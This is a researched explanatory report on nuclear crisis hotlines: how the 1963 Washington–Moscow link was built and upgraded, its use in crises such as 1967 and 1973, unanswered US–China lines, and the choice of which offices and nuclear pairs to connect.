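# Crisis hotlines between nuclear powers, and how to build one that withstands AI speed and disinformation

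## What a nuclear hotline is and how the first ones were built

A nuclear hotline is a dedicated, always-ready communication link that lets the governments or militaries of nuclear-armed states reach each other in a crisis. The oldest, officially called the Direct Communications Link, joins Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Other pairs of states, including India and Pakistan and the two Koreas, later set up their own links.

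The case for a hotline assumes that hardly any leader would choose nuclear war, so one would more likely start from an accident, a misreading of the other side's moves, or a late or garbled message. As Miller (2020) explains in *Nuclear Hotlines*, a fast, private line lets leaders explain their actions before the other side acts on a mistake. Strategists also saw a use for hotlines in wartime, when the two governments would need a way to talk to agree on limits and, later, on how to stop fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed a hotline in 1958, warned that the facilities for such talks might not exist "unless somebody has thought to provide them".

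Early warning is the detection of an attack while the missiles are still in flight, usually by satellites that pick up the heat of a launch and radars that then track the missiles. It can be wrong, as in November 1979, when NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers, had a false alarm of a full Soviet strike. Early warning is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. NC3 connects leaders to their own forces, while a hotline connects them to the adversary. Decision time is the time a leader has between a credible warning and the last moment when a response is still possible. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so decision time is shorter than that.

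Escalation happens when each side in a conflict answers the other's last move with a bigger one, until both are fighting with more destructive weapons or for higher stakes than either wanted. A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or images in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. A convincing deepfake of a president announcing an attack could set off escalation by itself, and a hotline is one of the few ways the other government could ask whether it was real.

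Advocates of new hotlines argue that the old equipment is inadequate now that machines are faster and fakes are more convincing. Sceptics reply that hotlines fail mainly for political reasons, because leaders do not use them or do not believe the messages they receive. Both sides can find support in how the first hotline was created.

### Eleven and a half hours in October 1962

On 26 October 1962, during the confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, a messenger brought a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to the US embassy in Moscow. It arrived at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Embassy staff translated the letter and put it into a telegram headed 7 p.m. Moscow time. The text reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. The telegram, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records all these times. The total delay was eleven hours and thirty-two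 minutes. The embassy's work took a little over two hours, and getting the telegram from Moscow to the president's staff took the other nine.

This delay may have been longer than most. *High-Stakes Hotline*, an article in the regional newspaper 27east, puts the usual delivery time for diplomatic messages during the crisis at six hours.

A second, harsher message from Khrushchev arrived the next morning, before President John F. Kennedy had answered the first. It demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, noticed that the letter to Kennedy contradicted what Khrushchev had told U Thant, the acting UN Secretary-General, and Kennedy's advisers were not sure which had come first. They were guessing at Soviet intentions partly because they did not know the order of the messages.

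Kennedy answered the first letter and set the second aside. His reply, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), left Washington at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, more than thirty-four hours after the messenger had reached the embassy. Transit took the first eleven hours. For almost twenty-three more, the letter was in the White House while Kennedy and his advisers argued over it and the one that followed. An instant connection would have saved the transit time and perhaps some of the confusion, but not the time spent deliberating.

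By then both leaders were using the news as a quicker channel. Kennedy released his telegram to the press as he sent it. Khrushchev broadcast his reply on Radio Moscow because, as Simon and Simon (2020) recount in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, he did not want to wait for diplomatic channels. Kennedy's next message, the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), opens by acknowledging that he was answering the broadcast before its official text had reached him. The White House gave that answer to reporters at 4:35 p.m. on 28 October, and the telegram is timed at 5:03. Broadcasting was fast, but it gave the two governments no privacy in which to explain a concession.

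### From a working paper to an agreement

The idea of a direct line was several years old by then. The Soviet Union had proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954. In 1960 Jess Gorkin, the editor of the American magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking both leaders for a telephone link. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed history of the equipment, US military officers and diplomats reportedly objected to the idea of a president talking to the Russians without their knowledge. In 1962, months before the crisis, each government included better communication between heads of government in its draft treaty on general disarmament. Neither draft had a realistic chance of being adopted, and the Soviet side would not separate that item from the rest of its programme.

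After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States separated the hotline from its broader disarmament proposals. On 12 December 1962, its delegates in Geneva gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the main forum for arms talks, a working paper on reducing the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". They argued that its measures, which included a direct link between capitals, could go forward singly or together. The Americans wanted to keep the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis that moved too fast for normal consultation, but saw no need to list in advance every situation that would qualify.

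Moscow accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two delegations signed a Memorandum of Understanding on 20 June. It was the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone. Britain had tried to join and failed. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step". The line opened on 30 August.

The link used no new technology, since teleprinters, transatlantic cables and cipher machines were all in commercial use before the crisis. The change between the summer of 1962 and the spring of 1963 was that the two leaders wanted a line more, which is good evidence for the political view of hotlines. The evidence is not complete, because the fault that frightened them was technical and ordinary engineering fixed it.

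### How the first link worked

The agreement itself is a few sentences long. The Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding … Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (2021) includes it with its technical annex. Each government's two main duties were to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and to deliver any message from the other side promptly to its own head of government. The text does not require either government to reply to messages or to use the line at all.

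Under the annex, each country gave the other teleprinters for its own language. A teleprinter is an electric typewriter that sends each keystroke down a line as electrical pulses and prints the characters it receives. The United States sent four sets with the English alphabet to Moscow, and the Soviet Union sent four sets with the Russian alphabet, made in East Germany, to the Pentagon. Both countries included a year's supply of spare parts.

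To send a message from Washington, an operator in the Pentagon typed it in English. A cipher machine next to the teleprinter combined each character with a random one from a punched paper tape. The scrambled text travelled through the first transatlantic telephone cable to London, then by way of Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. There, a machine used an identical tape, synchronized with the first, to remove the random characters, and a teleprinter printed the original English for Soviet translators. Moscow sent its messages in Russian, and American translators put them into English. Each side therefore received the other's exact words, and no translator on the sending side could change the meaning before the message left.

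The operators used each stretch of tape once and then destroyed it. If the tape is truly random and nobody has copied it, an eavesdropper can learn nothing from the scrambled text. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which delivered them to the terminal there. The Soviets had insisted on making their own tapes, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. The cipher machine, the ETCRRM II, came from a Norwegian company that sold it for about $1,000. Because anyone could buy one, neither side had to show the other any of its secret cryptography.

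A second circuit ran by radio from Washington through Tangier, in Morocco, to Moscow. Operators used it to coordinate their work, and it could take over when the cable failed. A Danish bulldozer driver cut the cable near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up. Under the annex, the United States paid the rent for the cable as far as London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch between Moscow and Helsinki, and they split the rent for the section between London and Helsinki.

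The teleprinters ran at 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, at roughly 3,000 words, would have taken about 45 minutes to send. Drennon (1977) estimated in *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a Pentagon memorandum declassified in 2013, that a message of two or three sentences could go out within five minutes of the president's approval, and that translating an incoming government message had taken about ten minutes. These estimates exclude the last step, from the Moscow terminal to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. The Americans did not know how messages reached him, though experience suggested that it happened very fast.

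On the opening day, Washington sent "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", a line that tests every letter and number key. Moscow answered with a poetic description of the city's setting sun. (Crypto Museum dates the opening to 13 July 1963, the day the American teleprinters left for Moscow.) The two sides have tested the link ever since. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, Washington transmits on every even hour and Moscow on every odd hour. The operators send poems, short stories and passages about nature or music, and avoid politics.

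The American terminal was in the National Military Command Center, in the basement of the Pentagon. The White House had no terminal until 1967, when the first Soviet crisis message arrived and Defense Secretary McNamara was surprised to learn that the line ended in his own building. He immediately ordered a connection to the White House. The Moscow terminal's location is less certain. Brezhnev once told American reporters that it was in the Communist Party headquarters, across Red Square from the Kremlin, where many people assumed it was.

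### Why text, and why there was no red telephone

The designers chose text first of all to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. On a telephone, the two leaders would have depended on an interpreter working at speed, as the Arms Control Association notes in *Hotline Agreements* (2020), while a written message gives time to read carefully before responding. A tired or angry leader who hears a threat by telephone also has to answer before an adviser can correct the wording. Writing also gives both sides the same exact record.

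Another reason was that engineers in the early 1960s could hardly encrypt speech strongly enough for conversations at this level. Better methods appeared in the 1970s, but they were national secrets that Washington could not share with Moscow. One-time tape worked for text, and both sides could inspect every part of it.

That second obstacle no longer exists. Since 1990, a separate Direct Voice Link has connected the two presidents' offices over the hotline's satellite circuits. The presidents use it mostly for calls that their staffs schedule in advance so that interpreters can be present. But the two governments have agreed to use only the written link for top-level crisis messages. They kept text for crises long after speech became practical, which suggests that they worried more about hasty words than about the state of voice encryption.

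The red telephone to Moscow on the president's desk is fiction. The 1958 novel *Red Alert* features a direct telephone line, and films such as *Dr. Strangelove* and *Fail Safe*, both from 1964, popularised the image. The US military did use red telephones, but on an internal network that connects the president with American command centres. The Jimmy Carter Library in Atlanta displays a red telephone labelled as having served on the Moscow hotline, which Crypto Museum lists as a mistake.

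### Satellites, fax and e-mail

The existing line was a weak basis for crisis communication because a farmer could cut it with a plough. On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat, a commercial network, and the other through the Soviet Molniya II satellites. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required each country to provide a ground station on its own soil for the satellite system that the other contributed. Each could also install as many terminals as it liked, provided that only one location was connected at a time. The hotline still used one-time tape to encrypt messages.

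Building and testing the satellite circuits took more than six years. The Molniya satellites had elongated orbits, so the American ground station at Fort Detrick in Maryland had to switch from one satellite to the next every four hours. Until the satellite circuits entered official service on 16 January 1978, the hotline depended on cables, and by 1977 it had a second one, across the Atlantic to Rome. Drennon noted that the satellites already worked reliably and could be used if necessary. Once they were in service, the two sides closed the radio circuit and kept a cable as a backup.

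The two governments also made a cheaper improvement that needed no new hardware. On the same day in 1971, they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, it named the hotline as the channel for situations that called for "prompt clarification". A protocol that took effect in March 1977 reduced the most urgent notices to a code word and a number. "ATOM 222" meant that missile warning systems had detected unidentified objects and that the sender wanted an urgent explanation. Both terminals already held the full text, so the operators had to send only the code word and number.

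President Ronald Reagan proposed the next upgrade in May 1983, after a study Congress had ordered on ways to lower the risk of nuclear war. The resulting agreement of 17 July 1984, which the U.S. Department of State reproduces as *Agreement … To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*, added fax machines of the same make and model at both ends, so leaders could send maps, charts and handwriting. Floppy disks of random data replaced the paper tape. Fax service began in 1986, and the teleprinters ran alongside it until 1988. Also in 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, used the link to send a thirteen-page handwritten letter.

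Published transmission speeds for the fax differ. The agreed standard allowed 6 to 15 seconds per page, while the manufacturer listed 40 seconds for the Pentagon's model. At either speed, a long letter took minutes to send, compared with most of an hour by teleprinter.

Since 1 January 2008 the hotline has been a dedicated computer network. The leaders' messages travel as e-mail and the operators coordinate by chat, over two satellite circuits and a fibre-optic cable that replaced the old backup line. Transmission is almost instantaneous, so the remaining delay comes from the people who write, approve, translate, deliver and read the messages.

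The hotline was valuable for more than its speed. Simon and Simon point out that ordinary diplomatic channels had become as fast by the late 1960s, yet leaders kept using the hotline, for instance during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. They argue that the choice of channel is itself a signal. A leader who writes privately, on a line both sides keep for emergencies, invites the other to treat the message as sincere for as long as the crisis lasts. The evidence for this is limited. It comes from two crises, in 1967 and 1973, that both ended well, and mostly from Western documents, so it cannot show how often the invitation fails. But if Simon and Simon are even partly right, making the hotline faster would add little, because it already carries messages faster than leaders respond to them.

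### Its condition in 2025 and 2026

Little is public about the link's current state, and secrecy is part of its design. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985) describes it as "a permanent, rapid, reliable, and private means" of communication between the two heads of government. Under the directive, only the president may disclose that anyone has used it. The lack of public reports therefore doesn't show whether the hotline is still in use or whether it works.

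Miller wrote that the hotline had been in continuous service up to 2020. In August 2021, the Russian Foreign Ministry published a graphic of the equipment at both ends. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, updated in September 2023, still describes the 2008 e-mail system.

Recent public news is about telephone calls between the Russian and American presidents. In October 2026, *Песков* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета (Rossiyskaya Gazeta), quoted the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as saying that Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump constantly assure each other that they are ready to talk at any moment. They had last spoken by telephone on 9 October, mainly about the war in Ukraine. Such calls make a written emergency line less necessary from day to day, but they are not evidence of whether that line would carry a message in a crisis.

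## When hotlines were used, ignored or abused

The public record of hotline use is short, and most of it is old. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) counts eleven known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used their hotline during the Cold War. Scholars can easily read the messages from only one of them, the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. For the rest, and for hotlines between other states, the evidence is a handful of declassified documents, memoirs, officials' remarks and think-tank reports.

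### June 1967: twenty messages in six days

The crisis began on 12 May 1967, when the Soviet leadership gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt moved forces into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war. Moscow backed Egypt and Syria while Washington backed Israel, so a war could have drawn in both superpowers, but neither used the hotline for more than three weeks. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged letters on 27 and 28 May through ordinary diplomatic channels, and Moscow did not answer Johnson's request for parallel action.

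Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June. Kosygin's first hotline message, which urged the United States to restrain Israel, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. Johnson's reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, reached Moscow exactly an hour later. In it, he promised to use American influence to end the fighting and pointed to the UN Security Council, which was about to meet. An ordinary telegram could have carried most of what either message said. Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow had drafted Kosygin's message before the war started, because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had joined the fighting hours earlier. They think it may have been meant to buy time for the Arab armies. The Soviet records now open are not enough to confirm or refute this.

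Johnson's reply also caused a small misunderstanding. The American operators had asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier and, on the Soviets' advice, addressed the message to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviet side wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the story as Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow, remembered it in 1968. The American file copy begins "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so the operators probably changed the greeting at the terminal.

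On 6 June Johnson asked Moscow to support a ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and in that time the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson believed that Kosygin by then wanted to back away from that wording, and that Washington would probably have agreed to a withdrawal if Moscow had insisted on one. Simon and Simon found that Moscow had authorised the ceasefire without withdrawal as a fallback, in such a hurry that a deputy foreign minister telephoned New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. On either account, the Soviet leadership could reach the American president faster than it could direct its own diplomats, and it may have lost a concession as a result.

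The same message from Johnson complained that the Soviet media were accusing American forces of taking part in the attack. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether they had seen any American planes in the fighting. The ships had seen none, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

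The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces torpedoed an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin about the attack and that American aircraft were flying to the scene, before Moscow could mistake them for an intervention in the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Thompson thought this was the right way to use the link and that it made a big impression on the Russians.

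Two days later Kosygin sent an ultimatum over the same line. Israel was advancing into Syria, and he wrote that unless it stopped within hours the Soviet Union would take its own steps, "including military", which might bring the two powers into a clash and "a grave catastrophe". The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times at which the messages moved that morning, in Washington time:

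| Sender | President approved | Sent | Received at the other terminal | Reached the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin | – | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 |
| Johnson | 9:30 | 9:39 | not recorded | – |
| Kosygin | – | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 |
| Johnson | 10:50 | 10:58 | not recorded | – |
| Kosygin | – | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 |
| Johnson | 11:54 | 11:58 | 11:59 | – |

Kosygin's messages took 17, 21 and 12 minutes to get from the Moscow terminal to Johnson, including translation. Johnson approved his replies 25, 45 and 11 minutes after receiving them.

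Saunders, in *Memorandum for the Record*, recorded the CIA director Richard Helms's recollection of the meeting in the White House Situation Room, where people spoke in the lowest voices Helms had ever heard at such a meeting. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure that it contained the word "military", which he could do only because each side sent its messages in its own language. Some of those present worried that a polite answer would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm reply anyway, but he also ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning. Helms had pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the turn to Moscow at once.

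The tension eased when a televised session of the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. By then Israel had taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller counts the ultimatum as a moment when the hotline made the crisis worse. Simon and Simon mostly credit the Americans' level-headed reaction for the outcome. They also note a drawback of the hotline's speed. A KGB officer in Washington had been told to sound out a State Department official over lunch about how the United States would respond to a Soviet intervention, but the leaders had exchanged six messages before the lunch could help.

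### Pressure by hotline in 1971, 1973 and 1979

In December 1971 India and Pakistan were at war over East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Soviet Union supported India, and President Richard Nixon feared that India would attack West Pakistan next. On 12 December his administration used the hotline for the first time. In *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon complained that he had waited 72 hours for a Soviet reply and warned that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later wrote that the purpose was "to keep up the pressure".

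The answer arrived at 5 a.m. the next day. The State Department's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon* reproduces its three sentences, in which Moscow said only that it was clarifying the circumstances in India. "Obviously we are still in a holding pattern," Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, told him. A fuller reply came early on 14 December, with Indian assurances about West Pakistan, but Haig and Kissinger found it vague. They pressed the Soviet chargé d'affaires that day and the next, as the State Department's *Message From the Government of the United States*, a summary written for China, describes. The real bargaining took place in these face-to-face talks. The war ended that week. Kissinger credited American pressure, but most other accounts of the crisis are critical of how the administration handled it.

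During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel was violating a ceasefire and had trapped an Egyptian army. Burr (2003) lists these messages among the declassified documents in *The October War and U.S. Policy*. Brezhnev then sent Nixon a graver letter on 24 October, published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*. He proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together, and said that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The published copy shows that the letter arrived at 10 p.m. but has no sign that it came by hotline.

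When Kissinger tried to reach Nixon, Haig said that the president had gone to bed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Within hours the United States put its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces, on DEFCON III, a raised level of readiness. The Americans had a clear written message and chose to answer it first with this military signal. "Words were not making our point," Nixon wrote in his memoirs. The Soviet Union did not send troops.

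Less is public about how the hotline was used over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Miller reports that President Jimmy Carter claimed to have used it to send the toughest message of his presidency. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

At least once, Moscow left the hotline unused in the kind of crisis it was built for. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. *Close Calls* (Taylor and Bean, 2022) notes that the Soviet military did not use the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched anything.

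### The calls China did not answer

In 1998, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. American officials used it to call after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. Both calls went unanswered, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a 2026 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposal by Karson and Koh.

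The two defence ministries have a separate line, the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), but either side must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That is far longer than any warning of a missile attack, and about fifty times as long as Johnson needed to receive and answer an ultimatum in 1967. The DTL can be useful for scheduling conversations between defence officials, but it is not a hotline in the ordinary sense.

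China left the DTL unused when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Karson and Koh point out that Beijing did not formally suspend the link in either case. After Pelosi's visit, it cancelled several other military dialogues, which made the DTL unusable in practice. Steins (2025) also writes in *Securing the Signal* that China refused to respond after the balloon incident.

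Researchers offer several reasons for the silence. One is that uncertainty about China's intentions may make its opponents more careful. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) cites the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao as saying that China fears its adversaries would use such channels to spread disinformation. According to Steins's reading of a working paper on nuclear risk reduction, China supports better communication only after the wider security situation has improved. These explanations call for different remedies. Proof of who sent a message might ease the fear of disinformation, but it would not give a government a reason to use a hotline if it wants its intentions to stay uncertain.

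Almost all of this record comes from American officials and Western researchers, who have had little reason to publicise calls that China did take. China's attitude may also be changing. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, Xi Jinping said both sides should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels.

### Military lines in Syria and South Asia

A deconfliction line links military commanders in the same area to keep their forces from clashing by accident. The line that American and Russian air operations centres used for Syria was among the busiest links between two nuclear powers. In 2017, officers used it as often as ten or twelve times a day, according to press reports that Miller cites.

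The US-Russian line in Syria did not prevent a deadly clash in February 2018. In Steins's account, Russia had started to use the line for ambiguous threats, so each side doubted what the other said on it. Russia then warned the Americans to leave a position before an attack. They replied that they were staying, but Russia misread their intent and went ahead, and dozens of Russians were killed or wounded. James Mattis, then the US defence secretary, gave the Senate a different account that April, saying that the Russian command in Syria had assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people. Many were in fact Russian private contractors.

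The line itself worked in both versions, but the difference between them matters to anyone writing rules for such a line. If Steins is right, the two sides needed to agree on what phrases such as "we are holding our position" meant. If Mattis is right, an agreed vocabulary would not have helped, because the Russian officers gave a clear answer that was either dishonest or uninformed.

After the 1971 war, India and Pakistan set up a telephone link between their directors general of military operations. Walker and Wehsener write that for decades it had a reputation for being "noisy and unreliable with frequent breakdowns". In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, while false reports of the fighting spread in both. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced on 10 May that the Pakistani director had called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 that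 afternoon, and that the two had agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m.

The call may have contributed little to the decision to stop fighting. The United States had been pressing both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either of them did, though India says the two militaries settled it directly. Even if the politicians had already decided, someone still had to set a time and pass it to the forces, and the two officers with the authority to do so had a line to each other.

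### Sorting the failures

Walker and Wehsener wrote their report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank that is also developing CATALINK, a proposed last-resort hotline for several countries. They divide hotline failures into four categories. Operational failures come from poor upkeep, testing or practice. Accidental failures come from unexpected breakdowns, storms or staff mistakes. Adversarial failures are deliberate, such as sabotage, jamming, hacking or impersonation. Institutional failures come from governments' habits and procedures, including a refusal to pick up.

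Accidental cases show that equipment can matter even when everybody wants to talk. On 11 September 2001 President Vladimir Putin, worried by the raised alert of American forces, tried to speak to President George W. Bush, but the White House could not reach Bush aboard Air Force One to connect them. In 1961 a failed link between two American headquarters cut the bomber command off from its early warning stations, and its officers wondered whether an attack had begun. That was a domestic line, but a hotline that goes dead in a crisis could cause the same fear.

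The table below applies the four categories to the main hotline cases. The last column is a judgement.

| Case | Category | Would better equipment have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan line breaks down for decades | Operational | Yes |
| Bulldozer and plough cut the Washington–Moscow cable | Accidental | Yes |
| Putin cannot reach Bush, 2001 | Accidental | Yes |
| North Korea blows up its liaison office with the South, 2020 | Adversarial | No |
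| Washington and Moscow leave the hotline idle before the 1967 war | Institutional | No |
| China does not answer, 1999, 2001 and 2023 | Institutional | Only if fear of false messages was the reason |
| DTL requires 48 hours' notice | Institutional | No |
| Threats and pressure, 1967, 1971 and 1979 | None | No |

The last row shows a gap in the scheme. Kosygin's ultimatum arrived quickly and intact, so nothing in the system failed, yet it was among the most dangerous messages the hotline ever carried. Steins's later paper for IST partly fills this gap by treating threats and strategic silence as a separate, diplomatic kind of risk.

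The categories also overlap. Walker and Wehsener use the same noisy India–Pakistan line to illustrate wear and tear, insufficient upgrades and lack of trust. Most of their eighteen examples do not involve crisis links between governments; they include a mistaken missile alert in Hawaii and wartime sabotage in Yugoslavia. The scheme works better as a checklist for designers than as a count of how hotlines have failed. Even so, the five problems Walker and Wehsener consider easiest to fix are all operational or institutional, and the remedies are mostly maintenance, rehearsal and clear procedures.

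### Whether the problem is political

This record gives sceptics of new hotlines a strong case. In 1967 a Soviet threat sent by teleprinter and punched tape reached the president in 17 minutes. In 1971 Washington waited because Moscow was still consulting India. In 1999 and 2001 China was silent because Beijing chose to be. A faster or tougher network would have delivered the threats a little sooner, but it would not have made anyone take a call they did not want to take. According to a Chatham House study quoted by Miller, hotlines "only work if both sides trust the person on the other end", and such trust is scarcest in the crises for which governments build them.

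New equipment could do harm. A government that benefits from keeping its rival uncertain has a reason to refuse a reliable link or to demand something in return. Karson and Koh note that China has sought concessions for joining earlier arrangements with the United States. Once a link exists, either side can withhold it to show displeasure, as China did in 2022. A faster link can also push leaders to act before slower and better information arrives. On this view, a government worried about nuclear war should focus on persuading the other side to answer, since an engineering project lets both sides claim progress without solving that problem.

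Miller grants much of this and still calls the hotline an insurance policy worth having. A hotline cannot make governments talk, but it gives them a way to do so if they want to. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban crisis without one, using telegrams and a radio broadcast. Governments still need some channel that works, though, and ordinary ones may not survive a war.

Political will can change within a day. Moscow ignored the hotline for three weeks in 1967 and then was the first to use it, on the morning the war began. Equipment takes much longer to change, as the years spent on the satellite circuits showed, so a leader who decides at the last moment to call has only the links that already exist. Agreed rules for answering might make refusal rarer, but they also need a working line.

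The sceptics' evidence is also limited, because in every case above Washington and Moscow were at peace with each other and nobody was trying to destroy the link between them. Taylor and Bean, drawing on the strategist Desmond Ball, point out that two of the hotline's three official purposes, controlling escalation and ending a war, have never been tested in practice. Ball expected the link to fail at both. Since all these crises stopped short of nuclear war, the record will show few failures from blast, jamming or sabotage, however likely those would be in a war.

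A few cases are enough to disprove sweeping claims. The 1967 ultimatum shows that a working hotline does not guarantee calm, and the USS Liberty message, sent two days earlier between the same two suspicious governments, shows that a hotline can be useful despite hostility. The cases can't yield a success rate, because states have no duty to report when they use a hotline, so quiet successes may be missing. The known outcomes also have other possible causes, such as Israel having reached its objectives by 10 June. "Hotlines mostly fail for political reasons" fairly describes the known cases, but it is a poor forecast for a war between the two states on the line. Calls that Beijing didn't answer are not evidence for buying new hardware, so anyone proposing a tougher network has to argue from what could destroy or corrupt the existing one.

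## Choosing whom to connect

Whoever builds a hotline has to decide which states it will connect, and at what level within each government, before specifying the equipment. The hotline could link heads of government, defence ministries, commanders in the field, or duty offices staffed day and night.

### Which office should answer

Whoever answers should have the authority to settle what the call is about. Usually only a head of government can order nuclear use or offer a major concession, so a link meant to prevent nuclear war has to reach that person. But leaders have little first-hand knowledge of events. In June 1967, for example, the Soviet leadership had to ask its own ships' crews whether American planes had joined the fighting.

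Deconfliction lines connect field commanders because they know sooner than their governments what their aircraft are doing and can turn them around. But these officers cannot speak for their government's intentions or for forces outside their command. If Mattis's account of the 2018 clash in Syria is right, the Russian officers on the line said the attackers were not theirs, and the attack went ahead.

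Defence ministries come between the two, but their place in the chain of command varies by country. China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and the defence ministry has little command authority. The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* shows that the American official's counterpart, Major General Ye Jiang, came from an office of that commission. A line that ends at the ministry may therefore reach people who have to consult others before they can give a useful answer.

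A risk reduction centre is a permanently staffed office that exchanges routine notices, such as missile test warnings, with its counterpart abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one each. The officers cannot negotiate, but they can confirm at night, without waking a minister, that a launch is a test their government had already announced.

Some hotlines are organized by subject instead of rank. *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) lists separate space and cyber lines between the United States and Russia, and between the United States and China. President Barack Obama used the cyber line with Russia before the 2016 election to warn Moscow against interfering. These lines connect specialists quickly, but events can be hard to sort by subject. If a military satellite goes silent, the cause could be debris, hacking or the start of an attack.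 A government with several lines therefore needs a rule for which one to use first.

Different levels of government can also share a circuit. The link between the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers runs through their directors general of military operations, according to Walker and Facini, and the two countries have switched it on and off several times. Sharing a circuit costs less than running a separate line, but a fault at the military office could cut off both levels at once.

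### Thirty-six pairs, ten with a link

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they form 36 possible pairs. Walker and Facini's atlas, which IST published in July 2022, maps the links on public record. By a count of its entries, ten pairs have or have had at least one link.

| Pair | Between leaders | At other levels |
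|---|---|---|
| US–Russia | Direct Communications Link | Space; cyber; Ukraine deconfliction line; Syria line (discontinued) |
| US–China | Yes | DTL; defence audio and video links; space; cyber |
| US–Britain | Very likely, no public details | Several secure channels |
| US–India | Yes | National security advisers |
| Russia–Britain | Yes | None listed |
| Russia–France | Yes | None listed |
| Russia–China | Yes | Defence ministries |
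| India–China | Yes | Foreign ministries; army commanders on the border |
| India–Pakistan | Status unclear | Heads of military operations; sector commanders (status unknown); foreign ministries (probably obsolete); terrorism line (may never have opened) |
| Israel–Russia | None listed | Syria deconfliction line (contact has "effectively ceased") |

The count depends on what qualifies as a link. It falls to eight without the lapsed Israeli line and the US–British channels, which the atlas infers from long military cooperation. If close cooperation is enough, the count probably rises to thirteen, adding the United States and France, Britain and France, and the United States and Israel. Either way, most pairs have no publicly recorded link.

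The atlas is a starting point, but each entry needs checking before use. Its table dates the British–Russian link to 1996, while its text places the agreement soon after the Cuban missile crisis. It also describes the US–China leaders' line as apparently never used, even after the Belgrade embassy bombing, but Karson and Koh report that the Americans called and nobody answered. Links may also have opened or closed since 2022.

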